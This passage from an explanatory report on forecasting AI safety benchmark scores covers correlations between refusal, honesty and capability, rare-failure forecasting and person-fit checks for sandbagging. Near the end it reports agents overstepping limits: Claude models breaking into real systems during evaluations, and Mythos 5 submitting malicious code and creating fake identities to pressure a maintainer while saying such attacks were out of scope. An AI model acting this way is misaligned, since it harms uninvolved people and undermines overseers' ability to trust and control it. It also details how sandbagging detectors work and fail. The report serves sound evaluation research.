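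Real-world figures on hacking exist, but they are hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that after Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview, serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the increase may come from spending rather than the model's skill. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got only one low-severity vulnerability from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less certain.

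### How much a general score is worth

General scores can still give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Hazardous knowledge mostly rose from release to release in every model family that Jin and colleagues tracked, and hacking scores have risen alongside general scores. A large jump on general benchmarks is therefore a good reason to expect a jump in dangerous capabilities and to test for them sooner. Early warning needs only rough accuracy. However, a low general score is a less reliable guide than a high one because, as Epoch AI notes, a highly specialised model can have a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

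The shortage of data is a serious objection to relying on anything more exact. Seven or twelve models are too few to estimate an error reliably, and fewer still are near the frontier, where developers have to decide about safeguards. If the threshold for concern is 60%, an error of 7.7 points hardly matters for a model with a predicted score of 20%, but it matters a great deal for one with a predicted score of 55%. Evaluators could partly fix this problem by running the same hacking and biology tests, with the same tools and budgets, on several dozen existing models and publishing the prediction errors. That would show how well prediction works for ordinary models, but its accuracy for the next, stronger model would remain uncertain.

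Deliberate specialisation is harder to deal with, because general scores may not reveal it. The developer knows what training data it added or removed. It could train two small models, one with hacking material and one without, and use the difference in their scores to adjust its forecast for the large model, although the effect might change with size. Outsiders usually have neither the small models nor a full description of the training data, so they can't make this correction.

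## Predicting refusal, honesty and other safety behaviour

There is some reason to expect dangerous capabilities to rise along with other capabilities. General capability scores may be a poorer guide to safety behaviour, since developers can make equally capable models strict or permissive. A forecaster could instead predict one safety score from another. That should work if safe behaviour is a single trait, but not if refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and accepting correction are largely separate traits.

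### Safety benchmarks that follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores track general ability. They ran a principal component analysis on 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

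They were concerned that developers could present ordinary progress as safety progress. A strong correlation, positive or negative, helps a forecaster. If two scores are related by a straight line, the error from predicting one from the other is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the average. The last column below applies this formula, but the results are approximate because these are correlations between ranks.

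| Benchmark | Safe behaviour | Correlation with capability | Guessing error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 | 58% |
| CrowS-Pairs | not preferring stereotypes | 0.29 | 96% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing despite prompts designed to prevent it | −0.31 | 95% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | 87% |
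| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 74% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | 48% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with capability. The correlation for WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, is negative only because they counted a lack of that knowledge as safe. It therefore supports Jin and colleagues' finding that ordinary science scores predict hazardous knowledge. Resistance to jailbreaks, however, was nearly unpredictable from capability.

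Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability and scores on tests of behaviour do not, but they warned against relying on this distinction without measuring. Sycophancy supports their warning, because it is a behaviour whose correlation with capability was about as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks (0.675).

The scoring rule can matter as much as the behaviour being predicted. The Brier score, one test of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. On MMLU, Brier scores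 had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A forecaster could therefore predict the Brier score very well and still know little about whether the model is overconfident.

These figures come from a small sample of models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. As in the earlier example, such a wide range of ability tends to strengthen correlations. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the jailbreak correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.1, so even its sign is uncertain.

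### Strictness and truthfulness

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares eight safety benchmarks by fitting a separate IRT scale to each, then running a factor analysis on the resulting ability scores of 134 models. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance, two for 69% and three for 77%. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | Behaviour tested | Scored by | Factor |
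|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | text-similarity model | truthfulness |
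| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | matching phrases | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | handling health requests whose harm depends on context | matching phrases | contextual harm |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so models that refused harmful requests on one usually did so on the other. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), meaning that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

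Suppose a lenient model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones that look similar. It scores 70 for refusing harmful requests and 90 for answering harmless ones. A stricter model that refuses 95 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones scores 95 and 50. It may be no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and may just refuse at a lower level of suspicion. A more discerning model could refuse 95 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, scoring 95 and 90. The negative correlation between the two scores means that the 134 models differed more in strictness than in discernment. The correlation could disappear if developers got better at training discernment, and a forecaster relying on it would then underestimate how often the new models answer harmless requests.

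Averaging scores that conflict in this way also makes the average harder to estimate. When the researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three benchmarks measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. However, refusing harmless requests raises a model's reversed average, so it is a better measure of strictness than of safety.

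Strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01), so knowing how readily a model refuses would not help predict how truthful it is. The number of factors is less certain. One version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two, and the researchers are confident only that at least two are needed.

The factors may also reflect how the benchmarks are scored rather than the behaviour they measure. All five tests of refusing harmful requests are supposed to measure the same behaviour, but they are spread over all three factors. Each factor corresponds exactly to one scoring method: language models score the four strictness benchmarks, phrase matching scores the two for contextual harm, and smaller specialised models score the two for truthfulness. With only eight benchmarks, this could be a coincidence. Rescoring the AdvBench answers with a language model would be a simple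 way to check.

### Benchmarks with the same label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that scoring methods matter in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or privacy. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

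Unlike capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models in different orders. Many correlations within refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) were close to zero or negative. A shared "refusal" label is therefore not enough to justify predicting one benchmark's results from another's, even though HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models similarly.

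Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared an IRT fit that gave each model one ability for both benchmarks with a fit that gave it a separate ability for each. They scored each fit's predictions of held-out answers on the scale from 0.5 to 1 that Hardy and colleagues used. Separate abilities raised the score by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. The largest improvement, 0.062, was for pairs of a refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark (a test of whether a model refuses harmless requests). These differences are small, but they follow the same pattern as the rankings.

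Benchmarks that were scored in the same way often agreed more than benchmarks that shared a label. In a regression covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a score format had about twice the effect of sharing a label (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between scoring by a language model and all other scoring, the format effect rose to 0.526 and sharing a label no longer helped predict agreement. A forecaster might therefore predict one benchmark's score from another's quite accurately because both use the same kind of judge. Such a prediction would be useful for filling in a score matrix, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves.

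Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabelled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model must choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, much as Burnell and colleagues' factor analysis had suggested. Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated positively with scores on the questions that gave enough information to answer (0.77) and negatively with scores on the ambiguous ones (−0.37).

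*BenchMIRT*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), looks for such mixtures item by item. It fits a multidimensional IRT model to 100 models' answers on six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Without labels for the two types, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interpreted as safety and general reasoning. BBQ and WMDP correlated more with the reasoning dimension than with the safety dimension. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts correlated with safety, while its harmless ones correlated with reasoning.

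HarmBench also measures more than one thing. In Ai2's analysis, its ordinary harmful requests followed the safety dimension, but its copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, followed it much less. Predicting a model's total HarmBench score therefore partly means predicting its developer's copyright policy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also found that a single factor could not explain HarmBench answers in another set of models, though it could not identify what the additional factors measured.

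### Correlations that faded with more models

Agents add another difficulty, because few models have complete results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026; not the STAR group) ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. Three of these had results from enough models for a comparison. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

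Among seven models, those that did better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between MMLU and recognising harmless records also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. The hacking correlations from CAISI's seven models could be just as unstable.

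Eighteen models is also a small sample. The correlation was +0.02 across all of them, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when each developer's models were left out in turn. The data are good evidence that the trade-off seen in seven models was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the two scores are unrelated.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more capable models behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. Among the first 21 models, the correlation between capability (an average of MMLU and GPQA) and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. After the researchers added 19 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was +0.07. The change from −0.44 to −0.16 may be due to chance, since its 95% interval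 runs from −0.25 to +0.78, and a forecaster shouldn't rely on either correlation.

As with calibration, how R-Judge scores are calculated affects how well other scores predict them. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69 (recall 1, precision 0.527). Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. MMLU scores predict F1 on R-Judge (correlation 0.76) but not the share of safe records that a model correctly recognises (correlation 0.16).

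### Evidence for a general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found much more unity. It tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight, in 904 conversations. Many last several turns and give the model a reason to misbehave, such as a user who claims expertise and pushes it to withdraw a correct criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the results from 1 to 5.

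The largest component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the next for 7.8%, and parallel analysis kept only the first. Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours loaded positively on it. The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113, so the component accounted for only about 1% of its variance. Petrova and Burden interpret the negative sign as a possible conflict between self-preservation and alignment, but with 24 models a loading this small is indistinguishable from zero.

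They suggest that a model's general alignment score might predict behaviours nobody has tested, but they did not try this. The result makes it plausible, at least within their own set of scenarios. The general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index in the 19 models that had both. By the formula above, predicting it from capability alone would leave about 69% of the error from guessing the average.

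Petrova and Burden's results may differ from those of the other studies partly because of how they tested the models. The same judge scored every behaviour on the same scale, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared judge makes scores more alike. None of the six categories of behaviour focused on over-refusal, which conflicted with refusing harmful requests in the earlier studies. There were also fewer models than behaviours, so the detailed structure may not be stable.

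These relations may change over time. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more sycophantic, but in the 2026 study, resisting sycophancy loaded positively on a general factor that rose with capability. The two studies tested sycophancy differently, and a positive loading doesn't guarantee that resistance to sycophancy itself improved with capability. Still, developers have had two years to train against sycophancy, and a forecaster using the 2024 relation could now easily predict the wrong direction.

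### Explanations for weak agreement

Weak correlations between safety benchmarks could mean that the benchmarks measure different behaviours. This is the most natural explanation for the weak correlation between strictness and truthfulness, since a model can refuse dangerous requests and still repeat popular myths. Desai and colleagues also don't treat weak agreement as evidence that benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have many parts. If this explanation is right, more data will not help predict one behaviour from another, and each behaviour needs its own test.

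Noisy scoring also weakens correlations, but random noise is probably too small to explain most of the disagreement. On repeated runs of TruthfulQA, the median model got a different verdict on 25% of the items. If these changes are independent, they mostly cancel out over 817 items and move the overall score by only about 1.2 points. The blackmail-and-leaking test is noisier. Its two halves had a correlation of 0.70, which implies that about 82% of the variance in its full scores is repeatable. Noise of that size would still weaken a correlation with capability by only about a tenth.

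Systematic scoring errors don't cancel in this way. If a phrase-matching program doesn't recognise how one developer's models usually decline, it will consistently mark their refusals as failures. AgentHarm also counts a harmful task as safe whether the agent refused it or tried and failed. Llama 3.1 8B got the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the worst score for recognising harmless records in R-Judge. It was one of the weakest at science questions, so its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence.

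A ceiling on scores can hide real differences between models. In Wang and colleagues' study, 11 of 22 models refused every request under one well-known jailbreak prompt. Scores from that prompt had a correlation of 0.50 with AgentHarm scores after adjustment for capability. Averaging over three prompts removed the ceiling, and the correlation rose to 0.72. The 95% interval was still wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and some correlation was expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

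*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* found even more models near the maximum score on Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile prompts written by people, where 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. A model that scores 95.7% fails 43 times in a thousand, and one that scores 99.9% fails once. This difference of about four points is well within the typical error of most prediction methods, but it could matter a great deal to anyone deploying the model.

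Developers' separate choices are the other likely cause. Wang and colleagues compared seven developers that each had at least three models in the enlarged sample. After adjusting for capability, they found that the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in ranks on blackmail and leaking and 57% on resisting jailbreaks. Petrova and Burden's ranking has a similar pattern. Mistral models took the bottom three places, and Mistral Large came last, below Mistral Small.

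This explanation is more encouraging for prediction, because a forecaster usually knows who made a model and can look at the developer's other models. But these predictions can fail if the developer changes its policy between versions. Training for many kinds of good behaviour at once could also create strong correlations between them, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their general factor may exist only for this reason. If so, the factor would poorly describe a model whose developer trained only for honesty.

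### Running fewer items and running none

A small number of items from a safety benchmark can approximate the full benchmark's ranking of models well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applied Fluid Benchmarking to six benchmarks. The researchers fitted item parameters to some models' results, then tested how well a few items reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten other models. The table gives the number of adaptively chosen items needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation from the same number of random items.

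| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing helped a lot on some benchmarks, but it was unnecessary on HarmBench and counterproductive on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test where about 556 random items were enough. SafetyBench had results for only 29 models, which may have made its item estimates less reliable. Some models can still be ranked in the wrong order when the rank correlation is 0.90, and that figure doesn't measure how close the estimated scores are to the actual ones.

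*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that adaptive testing with about ten items had 18% to 34% lower score error than choosing items at random on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so an evaluator who can run 50 items may not need item response theory.

All of these savings require the model to answer some of the benchmark's questions. There is much less support for predicting a model's results on a safety benchmark it has not started. Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking by predicting results on one capability benchmark from results on another. The researchers who applied the method to safety omitted this test, calling it ill-posed because safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm rather than one underlying ability.

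Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix has only one safety column, which is too few to show how predictable safety scores are in general. That column correlates most strongly with HumanEval, at 0.62. Predicting it from HumanEval would leave 78% of the error from guessing the average, whereas the best match for the median column would leave 24%. Even the 0.62 may be partly luck, since it is the largest of many correlations.

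The scores that Wang and colleagues published for 18 models allow a rough hold-out test. A straight line fitted to 17 models can predict the AgentHarm score of the eighteenth, and repeating this for every model gives these median errors on a 100-point scale:

| Basis for the prediction | Median error |
|---|---|
| Average of the other 17 models | 20.4 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 20.2 |
| R-Judge (recognising harmless records) | 20.9 |
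| InjecAgent (resisting hidden instructions) | 22.3 |

None of the three predictors was meaningfully better than guessing the average. Both safety benchmarks did slightly worse than the science test, so choosing a predictor because it is also about safety would not have helped. A method that combined many benchmarks might do better, but 18 models are too few to fit such a method reliably.

Prediction is most promising when the model has taken a very similar test. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so predicting one from the other would remove more than half of the error of guessing, at least for models like the 134 in the sample. But ten well-chosen HarmBench items reproduced the full benchmark's ranking with a correlation of at least 0.92. If an evaluator can query the model, those ten answers are probably at least as informative about HarmBench as all of SORRY-Bench.

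## Rare and model-specific failures that the predictions miss

Evaluators often run safety tests to find exceptions, which prediction methods tend to miss, so relying on predictions can hide some of the failures that matter most. Low-rank fits discard whatever is peculiar to one model on one benchmark, and the median error can be small even when a few predictions are far off. The rarest failures, however, would usually go unnoticed even if someone ran the test.

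### What is peculiar to one model

Each score in a matrix is the sum of three parts:

score = shared part + specific part + noise.

A model's score on a benchmark has three parts: a shared part that a forecaster can work out from the other cells, a specific part peculiar to that model on that benchmark, and noise from random variation between runs. If the cell is empty, the table contains no evidence about its specific part, because anything a forecaster could infer from the other cells would count as shared. A low-rank method therefore sets the specific part to zero, which is right on average across models but can be badly wrong for one of them.

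Suppose the shared part of a hacking score is 60, the specific parts have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Even a forecaster who knew the shared part exactly would have a typical error of √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3 points. Of 100 models with a prediction of 60, about five would have a true score above 70, and the forecaster could not tell from the matrix which five.

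Running the test once cuts the typical error to about 2 points. If the model scores 75, the best estimate of the model-specific part of its score is 15 × 36/40 = 13.5 points, so most of the 15-point gap from the prediction is probably real.

Models can also differ in ways that their scores don't show. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared 8,911 pairs of models and found 41 that could not be distinguished by a 40-item test on any of eight safety benchmarks. The two models in such a pair still got different verdicts on a median of 1,052 items in the full set of roughly 5,000. Some of these differences come from random variation between runs. The rest could matter to a developer who needs to know which harmful requests a model will carry out, and correctly predicting all eight scores would not show that.

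### Large errors behind a small median

BenchPress has a median error of 4.6 points. Suppose its errors followed a bell curve, and 1% of the predictions were then wrong by 40 points instead. This table shows how different summaries of the errors would change:

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Mean error | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| RMSE | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Error exceeded by 1 prediction in 200 | 19 | 40 |

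The median error hardly moves, even though 1% of the matrix's 8,568 empty cells is about 86 predictions. The RMSE rises more, but a reader who saw only the RMSE of 7.9 could not tell whether it came from a few very large errors or from slightly worse predictions everywhere, so an analyst has to report the largest errors as well.

Large errors are also more likely for some models than for others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were better for models with many known scores and a close match among the other models in the matrix. A new developer's first model may have neither, and a model with unusual training may have no close match. The 4.6-point figure is probably too optimistic for both kinds of model, which are also the most likely to have surprising weaknesses. Readers can see this risk if prediction intervals are wider for such models.

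### Failures too rare for the test

Running the test would reveal a large model-specific effect and correct a prediction that was off by 40 points, but it may not reveal a rare failure. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 500 random items has a 95% chance of missing the failure. In ten million uses, the same model would fail about 1,000 times.

| Failure rate | Chance that 500 items show no failure | Expected failures in ten million uses |
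|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 10 |

A perfect result on 500 items rules out failure rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 60,000 failures in ten million uses. Detecting a one-in-10,000 failure with 95% probability would take about 30,000 items. A prediction of the 500-item score, even if exactly right, would be no more informative than the score itself.

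A failure that is rare overall may be common in particular circumstances. Suppose that one use in 1,000 puts a model in a situation where it fails 10% of the time. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but an evaluator who knew about the situation could recreate it 30 times and have a 96% chance of seeing a failure. Choosing the right situation would save almost 30,000 items, far more than any of the item-selection methods can save, but it is hard to think of the situation in advance.

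Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training, and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

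Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this average is a poor guide to the risk. A preliminary scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents because it mistakenly omitted a set of transcripts with internet access.

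### Forecasting the worst queries

One way to study rare failures is to measure how close a model comes to failing. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal when tried once, even if one has a 1% chance of failure and the other a one-in-a-million chance. A test with no failures can therefore still contain information about risk.

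The researchers' method is based on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p).

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then extend the line to larger n. In practice, this means that the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is two-thirds:

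| Queries (n) | Elicitation probability (p) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻² = 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹·³³ = 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹ = 13% | forecast |

Many small risks can also add up. If each of n queries is tried once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

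Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. For most forecasts, they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the values of ψ, so that ordinary requests influence the forecast as well as extreme ones.

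The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

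The extreme-value method was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Its forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. The method underestimated the worst request's probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This difference is important because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

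In a more realistic but smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for signs of useful instructions. Forecasts for the worst request were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and they were right 75% of the time about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The researchers also forecast how system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would affect a model's choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are most needed when no prompt in the small test has made the model favour the bad answer. In those cases the method was only slightly better, with an error of 14 points compared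 with 18 for the bell curve.

All of these forecasts depend on later queries resembling the test queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a type that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, and if it doesn't, the ten highest probabilities do not reflect that type at all. A set of 90,000 queries has an 83% chance of including at least one. Attackers also change their queries in response to refusals, which Jones and colleagues did not test. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, whereas widely used models receive billions.

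The method also has to query the model itself. It can make a small test about as informative as a larger one, but it can't predict a model's score on a benchmark the model was never run on, because it uses no results from other models or benchmarks.

### Finding answers that don't fit

Fitted models can also help to find peculiarities once the AI model has answered some items. An IRT fit gives the probability P of passing each item, so an analyst can check whether a pattern of answers is plausible for a model of that ability. Such checks are called *person-fit* statistics. A common one starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

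l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)],

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Subtracting the value of l expected at the model's ability and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A very negative l_z means that the answers are unlikely for any model of that ability.

Suppose a model is expected to pass each of two easy test items 90% of the time and each of two hard ones 10% of the time. Its l_z is 0.7 if it passes only the easy items and −6.0 if it passes only the hard ones, although it scores 50% either way. In people, a pattern like the second can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

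*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses this statistic to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during an evaluation. The researchers instructed models to be especially cautious on HarmBench, either on every item (uniform sandbagging) or only on some of them (selective sandbagging). They set the alarm at a level that would also flag 10% of 171 models without such instructions. The table shows the share of runs that each check caught:

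| Check | Selective | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | 80–100% | 35% |
| Change in ability | – | 84% |
| Either check | 94–97% | 94–97% |

Person-fit statistics detect selective sandbagging because it produces an odd mixture of strict and lenient answers. They usually miss uniform sandbagging, because a model that is cautious on every item looks much like one that is always strict. A second check compares the model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging raised the typical model's apparent ability by 1.69 logits, while selective sandbagging raised it by about 0.3.

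The results are encouraging, but each percentage for selective sandbagging comes from only 10 or 11 runs. The lowest, 8 out of 10, has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The second check also needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, which may not exist for a new model. The researchers tested only models that were following instructions, and they acknowledge that a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

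A 10% false-positive rate also means that most alarms will be false if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models sandbag selectively and the check catches 9 of them. It will also flag 99 of the other 990 models, so 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, will be correct. An alarm is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it is weak evidence that the model is sandbagging.

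### An attack that the score would not have recorded

Person-fit statistics can only be applied to answers to items that someone has thought to write. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether seven models could find protected data in simulated computer networks. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

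In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
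|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models, combined | 44 | 0 |

A forecaster relying on the other six models would have expected such actions in about one run in 79, or 1.3%. The behaviour was largely specific to one model, and it wasn't rare in that model. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

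A score for this kind of test normally measures how far a model gets with the hacking task, so neither a perfect prediction of Mythos 5's score nor the actual score would have revealed the fake identities. UK AISI discovered the attack because its security team noticed data leaving the system through an anonymity network, and staff then read what the agent had done.

Asking the model about its intentions would not have been a reliable substitute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would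 do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be under test, so its good result is hard to interpret. These findings are also a reason for caution about the multiple-choice forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended situations.

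Järviniemi and colleagues have since built 100 simulated scenarios that test for this kind of attack and run them on eight models. Researchers could now predict how other developers' models would score on these scenarios, which they could not do before the incident because the evaluation did not exist.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

A model's behaviour can also change when several copies of it work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

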